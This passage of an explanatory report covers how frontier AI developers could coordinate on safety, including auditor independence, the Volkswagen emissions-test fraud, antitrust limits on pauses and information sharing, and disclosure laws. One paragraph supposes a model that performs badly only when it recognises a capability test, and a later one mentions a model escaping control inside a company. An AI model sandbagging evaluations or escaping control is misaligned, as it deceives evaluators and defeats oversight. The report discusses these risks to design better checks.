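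Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. The plants also reduced their pollution, presumably because they could no longer count on a false report. This is much stronger evidence than the history of INPO or ASRS because the researchers had a comparison group. However, they changed several things at once, so it is unclear how much random assignment and central payment would have achieved without the repeated measurements.

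AI developers could copy most of this. Each could pay into a fund, and an independent body could choose the evaluator and send a second team to repeat some of the tests. METR already takes no fees, but a developer can still choose which evaluators to admit. Random assignment would need a larger pool of qualified evaluators, since a developer that expects one of three teams can probably stay on good terms with all of them.

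### When the product recognises the test

An independent auditor can still get a false result if the product behaves differently during a test. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that could make them do this. US regulators tested cars on rollers in a laboratory, where the steering wheel hardly moves. The software used clues like this to recognise the test and turn the pollution controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

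More careful laboratory measurement would not have exposed Volkswagen's emissions fraud, because the laboratory's measurements were accurate. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy between laboratory and road emissions in 2014 by putting portable equipment in cars and driving them on ordinary roads. Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year, then admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators had threatened not to approve its next models.

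A model that performs badly only when it recognises a capability test would create the same problem for AI evaluators. The best equivalent of a road test is to examine the model's behaviour in the company's ordinary research. Tests built from recent, real tasks would also help, but the developer would have to let evaluators see those tasks. The Volkswagen case shows the value of a regulator that can keep a product off the market, because the company did not confess in response to the university's findings alone.

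### Do AI developers meet the same conditions?

Nuclear companies cooperate partly because an accident at one plant hurts them all. If the damage exceeds the plant's own insurance, American law makes the owners of the other reactors help pay for it. The public may also turn against all nuclear companies. AI developers have no comparable duty to pay for one another's disasters. A catastrophe caused by one company's model would probably bring strict rules for all developers, but after a smaller failure, customers might move to a rival.

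INPO, ASRS and ASIAS also operate alongside a regulator with legal power over their members. The NRC can shut a reactor, and the FAA can ground an airline. This power gives companies a reason to fix problems privately before the regulator finds them, and it offers some protection against cooperation that harms the public, such as German carmakers' agreement not to compete on cleaning exhaust beyond the legal minimum. In the United States, frontier developers have a voluntary accord but no regulator with similar powers over their models.

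The Frontier Model Forum meets the condition of having few members. It has six, compared with INPO's 22, so its members' chief executives could easily meet and question one another. A small group probably makes peer pressure stronger, though pooling data does not require one, since ASIAS has more than 220 operators.

Firms can also share safety information with foreign competitors. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, nuclear operators founded a world association modelled partly on INPO. Its Atlanta centre, which INPO runs, reviews some Chinese plants as well as American ones. However, INPO says that increasingly complex American export controls have limited what it can share in recent years. AI developers could face similar limits if governments treated safety information as a strategic asset.

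Other industries have found INPO hard to copy. In 2010, after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, people proposed it as a model for oil companies. In the talk *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*, former INPO head Ellis (2015) was still asking why nobody could replicate it.

Nuclear operators may be able to share safety information partly because they have fewer secrets to protect from each other. Most of them bought their reactors from the same few suppliers, and some sell electricity in different regions. The companies now designing new reactors are more like AI developers, because they compete on their designs. Gallier reports that INPO is preparing nondisclosure agreements so that it can talk to some of them.

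Safety also made nuclear operators more money, since plants with fewer emergency shutdowns produced more electricity. AI developers have a similar incentive to share jailbreaks, because customers want models that attackers can't easily misuse. They have much less incentive to report honestly on a pause, because a pause would delay products they could otherwise sell.

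## What does the law forbid developers to share, and what must they disclose?

Developers that agree to pause, or that tell each other when their next models will be ready, may break competition law. The main US rule, Section 1 of the Sherman Act, prohibits every "contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or divide up customers, as illegal per se, meaning illegal whatever the justification. They judge most other agreements by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

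Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, treats a coordinated pause as one of the hard cases. A court could easily see it as an agreement to restrict output, which is how many cartels raise prices. In its charter, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building human-level AI first. Section 1 covers only agreements, so OpenAI could stop competing on its own without violating it. But the other project would presumably have to accept OpenAI's help, and Felstead thinks the resulting arrangement might count as an unlawful agreement.

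Safety is a weak defence for an agreement that limits competition. In 1978 a society of engineers, whose ethics code forbade members to compete on price, argued before the Supreme Court that cheap engineering would lead to dangerous buildings. The court refused to consider this argument, because under the rule of reason courts judge an agreement by its effect on competition, and Congress has already decided that competition is good for the public. Developers who defended a pause by saying that racing is dangerous would be making much the same argument. They would do better to show that their agreement helps customers choose, as a common safety test might.

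### When sharing information is itself unlawful

Competitors can break the law by exchanging information even if they never agree on how to use it. In 1969 the Supreme Court ruled against makers of cardboard boxes who had told each other, on request, the latest prices they were charging particular customers. Each company remained free to set its own prices, but the exchange tended to keep prices steady. The court later explained that such exchanges are not always unlawful, and that much depends on the industry's structure and the nature of the information.

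An exchange is most suspect when a few firms dominate the market and the information is not public, identifies individual firms, and is current or about future plans. A pacing agreement could easily meet all these conditions, for example if one of a handful of companies privately told the others that the training run for its next large model would start in March. Information about a new jailbreak is also private and current, but a rival would learn almost nothing from it about prices or output, so the Frontier Model Forum's members run much less risk when they share it.

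The US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) used to publish safe harbours, conditions under which they would normally not challenge an exchange of information between competitors. The best-known set came from health care. A third party had to collect the data, the data had to be more than three months old, and at least five firms had to contribute to each statistic, with none supplying more than a quarter of it. The agencies withdrew these conditions in 2023. In December 2024 they also withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which Felstead says they considered outdated.

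The withdrawals did not change the law, but they left companies with less written reassurance. The old conditions would have been of little use for pacing. If only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google contributed to an average, it would fall short of the five-firm minimum, and at least one of the three would supply more than a quarter of the data. Each company could also subtract its own figure and learn the combined total of the other two.

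Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union likewise covers both agreements and exchanges of information. The European Commission's guidelines treat sharing future plans as especially serious, and a company that only receives such information may be liable. However, Article 101 allows a restrictive agreement that improves products or technical progress, as long as consumers get a fair share of the benefit, the restriction is necessary, and substantial competition remains. A developer could argue that safety benefits consumers, but it would have to prove that all of these conditions held, and an agreement among every leading developer might not leave substantial competition.

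### What happened when carmakers limited technology together

In January 1969 the US Department of Justice sued the four largest American carmakers and their trade association over smog controls. The companies had agreed to share patents on the equipment and develop it jointly, ostensibly to clean the air sooner. The government alleged that they had agreed since 1953 not to compete in developing or installing it. For example, they had told California that they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models, but they fitted them to the 1966 models after the state approved four devices made by other companies in 1964.

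The carmakers settled later in 1969 without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement forbade them to jointly delay pollution controls and restricted their exchange of confidential technical information about those controls. Because the case never went to trial, no court ruled on whether a sincere version of the programme would have been lawful.

In 2021, the European Commission found that Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group had run a cartel from 2009 to 2014, although they had not fixed prices. Their diesel cars used a fluid called AdBlue to remove nitrogen oxides from exhaust. At regular technical meetings, the companies agreed on the size of the AdBlue tanks and on how far a car should travel between refills, and they reassured one another that none would clean exhaust better than the law required. The Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen about €875 million in total but did not fine Daimler,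 which had reported the cartel.

The carmakers' case was the Commission's first cartel decision based only on a limit to technical development. An agreement among AI developers to hold back more capable models would also limit technical development, so it could be illegal even if they never discussed prices. But the carmakers held back a technology that protected the public, while AI developers would be holding back one that might endanger it. That difference might help the developers under the EU's exemption, but US courts could treat it as another version of the engineers' argument.

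The Commission accepted some of the carmakers' cooperation, such as standardising the opening through which drivers refill the AdBlue tank. AI developers could make the same distinction in their common safety standards. An agreement to run at least ten tests leaves each company free to run more, but an agreement not to run or advertise more than ten would closely resemble the AdBlue cartel.

### The suit over the September announcements

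Four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September 2026 in a federal court in Northern California. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. They argue that the companies agreed on 12 September, when the other companies' leaders publicly endorsed Amodei's essay, to progress more slowly than they would have under competition, which would give subscribers less for their money (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). They also allege that the coordination began to take shape months earlier (Eastman, *Lawsuit Alleges Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google Made Illegal Agreement*, 2026).

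The lead attorney, Nick Rowley, also argued that AI could "kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies control the safeguards. This is an unusual position for an antitrust plaintiff, because the alleged harm to subscribers is that AI will improve too slowly.

None of the four companies had commented when the Associated Press reported the suit the next day. They have several possible defences:

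- **There was no agreement.** Plaintiffs need facts that point to an agreement, since companies may lawfully behave alike or express the same opinion. The leaders who replied to Amodei gave no figure for a slowdown. On the other hand, companies can make an agreement in public, and a proposal followed within hours by three acceptances looks something like one.
- **They were asking for a law.** The Supreme Court has long protected competitors who jointly lobby the government, even for rules that would reduce competition. The plaintiffs seem to have expected this defence. They say they do not object to the companies asking for regulation or even for an antitrust exemption.
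- **Nobody lost anything.** The plaintiffs would have to show that a subscription is worth less than it would have been, and it is hard to say how good ChatGPT would now be if Altman had never replied to Amodei.

Altman's reply could help either side. He wrote that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation "to begin the work of providing this confidence". The plaintiffs could argue that this shows OpenAI decided to go ahead without permission. OpenAI could answer that the work meant reassuring the public about its own safety practices, which requires no agreement with anyone else.

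By 22 September, the case had not moved past the complaint. Even a weak suit can discourage cooperation, because antitrust plaintiffs who win receive three times their losses, plus legal fees. Employees who discuss a pause with a rival must also expect lawyers to read their messages later.

### How developers can share information lawfully

Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, thinks the antitrust debate has made the law seem stricter than it is. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller says developers already have several ways to do safety work together, with different degrees of protection and oversight.

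A developer takes the least legal risk by deciding alone and publishing the result. OpenAI and Anthropic each published their loss curves this way, and Amodei was careful to call the steps Anthropic took in November "voluntary and unilateral". Conditional promises are riskier. In 2004 the head of Valassis, which printed newspaper coupons, told investors on a call the terms on which it would end a price war with its only major rival. The FTC brought a case over this invitation and settled it in 2006, without claiming that the rival had accepted. A chief executive who writes "we will delay our next model if our two competitors delay theirs" takes a similar risk, even though developers in an assurance game need to hear such promises from each other.

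Developers can also give their data to a third party that tells the others only an average or whether everyone complied, as airlines do through their ASIAS system. The third party has to remove enough detail. In 2001 a US appeals court allowed a suit against oil companies that had used a consultant to compile data on their employees' pay, partly because the results were detailed and current and the companies met to discuss them. An evaluator such as METR would take less legal risk by reporting "no violation this month" than by passing on when each company expected to finish training.

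If someone at a rival has to see the details, companies can use a clean team, a small, separate group of people who alone see the other side's data. Companies planning a merger often do this to study each other's contracts while still competing. Anthropic might, for example, appoint two security employees and an outside lawyer to read OpenAI's training logs. They could tell Anthropic's managers only whether OpenAI had kept its promise, and for an agreed period afterwards they could not work on Anthropic's models or prices. The method is harder to use for AI than for a merger, because the people best able to understand a training log are the researchers a company most needs to work on its own models.

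These methods reduce the risk from exchanging information, but they do not make a joint pause lawful. If the agreement to slow down is an illegal cartel, checking compliance through a clean team helps the developers carry it out.

Developers could ask the Department of Justice for a business review letter about the pause itself. They would describe their plan in detail, and the department would say whether it currently intended to challenge the plan. In 2000, for example, the department told an electricity research institute that it did not plan to challenge an exchange of cybersecurity information among energy companies. Felstead considers this route more onerous for companies than general guidelines. A letter also does not bind courts or private plaintiffs, so it would not have stopped the four subscribers from suing.

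Informal encouragement from officials gives even less protection. In 1940 the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of oil companies that had bought up surplus petrol to support its price, although the companies said that federal officials had known about the purchases and approved them. September's White House accord is voluntary, as Mascellino reports, so it probably would not excuse an agreement among developers to slow down.

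Only Congress could remove the risk completely, by passing an exemption.

### Should Congress grant an exemption?

Felstead argues that companies will avoid useful cooperation if they merely suspect it is illegal. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only models that were already public, and Felstead suggests fear of antitrust law may have been one reason. Deeper cooperation would involve unreleased models and private research, where the law is less certain.

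Felstead's proposals build on existing statutes. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already guarantees that courts will judge qualifying joint research by the rule of reason. It can also limit damages to the plaintiffs' actual losses, instead of three times that amount. But the act excludes agreements to restrict output. Felstead would amend it to allow restrictions that demonstrably reduce a risk, after a specific trigger such as the discovery of a dangerous capability. These restrictions would have to be transparent, temporary and open to review.

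Felstead's model for sharing information about dangers is a 2015 law that exempts companies from antitrust law when they share information about cyber threats for cybersecurity purposes. Congress could extend this exemption to the risks of frontier AI. The agencies could also restore their guidelines without waiting for Congress, and explicitly protect safety research in them. Felstead does not want AI companies to escape antitrust scrutiny in general, and notes that the industry already shows signs of concentration.

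In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts on a panel the Chamber assembled in November opposed an exemption, although many wanted guidance. One warned that a statute could become obsolete as the technology changed, whereas agencies can more easily amend or withdraw guidance. Another recalled a long history of industries "setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". In a well-known example from the 1970s, an employee of a company that made boiler safety devices helped write an official interpretation of the safety code. The company's salespeople then used it to persuade customers that a competitor's device was unsafe.

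The panellist who warned about an obsolete statute also objected to weighing safety against competition at all. The panellist argued that antitrust agencies are not experts on AI risk, and that if they accept less competition for the sake of safety, other industries will ask them to do the same for jobs or the environment. This objection is stronger against a pause than against sharing test results. An official could approve an exchange of jailbreaks without deciding how dangerous AI is, but approving a six-month pause means deciding that the danger justifies six months of slower progress, a judgment outside antitrust lawyers' expertise.

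Other critics doubt that the companies mean what they say. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for more regulation while seeking permission to limit development together, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Ferguson had voted against withdrawing the collaboration guidelines in 2024, and Felstead had hoped that this might mean interest in new ones. By October the Trump administration was calling the companies' efforts "moat-digging", or protecting themselves from competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

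The suspicion is reasonable because a slowdown could be profitable. Frontier developers spend heavily on each new model largely because their rivals do. If they all agreed to wait, each could keep charging for its existing model and put off the cost of the next one. Nobody could therefore tell from the exemption request alone whether a company was sincere or greedy.

Amodei asked in September for a narrow antitrust waiver covering "certain kinds of safety conversations". *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill. Law360 describes a request for a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown. A narrow waiver that lets an auditor tell each company whether the others have kept a publicly known rule would give them little information they could use to run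 a cartel, but a broad one would let the leading companies decide in private how fast the industry moves.

### What developers must disclose

A law that orders every developer to do the same thing largely avoids the antitrust problem, because a company that obeys it has not made an agreement with its rivals. One of the Chamber's panellists preferred this kind of regulation to any exemption. So far, the laws in California, New York and the EU mostly require developers to disclose how they manage risks and what has gone wrong.

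| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | Due on 1 January 2027 | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
| Training compute that triggers the main safety duties | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁵ operations |
| What the public sees | A safety framework and a report on each new frontier model | A safety framework and model reports | A summary of the training data and, where needed, summaries of safety documents |
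| What only officials see | Incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use | Incident reports | Full safety framework, model reports, technical documents and incident reports |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

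SB 53 places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework that explains how they test for catastrophic risks, when they would act on the results, and how they protect model weights from theft. They can be fined up to $1 million for breaking their own framework or making materially false statements about catastrophic risk. This gives outsiders some reason to believe a company's unverified claims, although the fine is small for a company that earns billions. The law also bars developers from retaliating against employees who report serious dangers.

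The most interesting duty for pacing requires large developers to regularly send California's emergency services office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The public cannot obtain these summaries through a records request. The state therefore receives confidential information about unreleased models, but this information comes from the company's own assessments, and the state has no inspectors to check them.

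When developers publish documents under SB 53, they may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full version for five years. METR negotiated similar terms for its report on Anthropic, and California has made them a general rule. But a company decides what counts as a trade secret unless the state challenges its decision.

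New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it close to California's law. The main differences are a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and a new office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. The regulator already examines banks, so the office might eventually gain staff with experience checking what companies tell regulators.

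The EU's AI Act sets the legal duties, and its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet them. Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the act and show in some other way that it does.

In the EU, developers tell officials much more than they tell the public. Under the code, a developer gives the EU's AI Office its full safety framework and a detailed report on each of its most capable models. It publishes only summaries, and only where they help to assess or reduce risks, and it can leave out commercially sensitive material. The law requires officials to protect trade secrets. Developers must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed or will pass 10²⁵ operations in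 training. A regulator may therefore learn of a large training run before it ends, and a pacing agreement would depend on that kind of information.

It is less clear which incidents developers must report in Europe. The act defines a serious incident in terms of AI systems, meaning finished products, and this definition fits the underlying models badly. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that following this wording alone could defeat the purpose of the rule, and that courts should also consider the law's aims and context. The question matters most when a model escapes control inside a company before it becomes part of any product. The EU's rules generally apply to models that a company puts on the market, so they might not cover one that only its own researchers use.

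### Most of this year's Claude models may fall below the threshold

California and New York both define a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, including later stages such as reinforcement learning. McCandlish says most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer. If so, California's SB 53 did not require Anthropic to publish a report on those models, though Anthropic would still need a safety framework if it had trained even one model above the threshold. The EU's threshold is ten times lower and would cover more of the Claude models.

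A threshold based on compute was attractive because developers could calculate a model's compute before training it, and nobody had to argue about how dangerous the model was. Anthropic (2026), in its June framework for federal legislation, instead proposed covering models capable enough to pose catastrophic risks, and only those from very large developers, identified by their revenue and spending. This would make it harder for developers to avoid the rules by training more efficiently, but someone would have to test a model to find out whether the law applied to it.

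### Amodei's proposed legislation

By June, Amodei had concluded that disclosure was not enough. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he compared frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, and wanted the government to be able to block or reverse the release of a model that did not meet high safety standards.

His November essay names five principles for federal legislation:

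1. Developers would have to assess the risks of their models.
2. Outsiders would test the models and audit the companies.
3. Evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's.
4. Speed limits would prevent AI from improving itself without restraint. A developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.
5. The government would help to pace the frontier, with the power to block risky training.

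The largest change from the state laws is that evaluators would no longer depend on an invitation. Gyges had objected that Anthropic could revoke METR's authority at any time, and a statute could prevent that. Amodei still opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposal met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, and describes Amodei as asking the government to impose his own rules on all his competitors. Axios reported in December that David Sacks had called the proposal "regulatory capture", which usually means that a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates. Here the fear is that the leading companies will write rules that they can afford to follow but new competitors can't.

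Some of the details count against this charge. Anthropic's June framework would exempt smaller companies through its revenue and spending thresholds. A scope based on capability would also bring the Claude models that current state thresholds appear to miss back under regulation, which a company that only wanted to burden others would be unlikely to request. A limit on using much stronger models would most restrict the company that has the strongest one.

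That last point depends on how legislators define "much stronger". If they compare a new model with the best in the industry, only the leader has to wait, and its rivals can catch up in the meantime. If they compare it with the same company's previous model, a company that is behind would have to wait every time it made a large improvement, which would help the leader stay ahead. Anthropic's rivals therefore have good reason to check the definition before deciding whether the rule is meant for safety or protects the leader from competition.

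Critics also have a stronger argument, which holds whatever Anthropic's motives are. The companies know far more about frontier AI than legislators do, so even an honest company will tend to propose the tests it already runs and the evaluators it already knows. Congress could reduce this problem by letting an agency choose the evaluators and set the tests, with advice from people who don't work for the industry or need its permission to do their research.

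Congress may soon become more willing to regulate AI. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) notes that Republicans have done little to regulate it, while Democrats, who take control of both houses in January 2027, have joined calls for legislation. President Trump has dismissed those calls and could veto a bill. Until a bill passes, a developer that wants its competitors to wait can follow Amodei's rules itself and hope that they do the same, but it still risks a lawsuit if it gets them to promise to wait.
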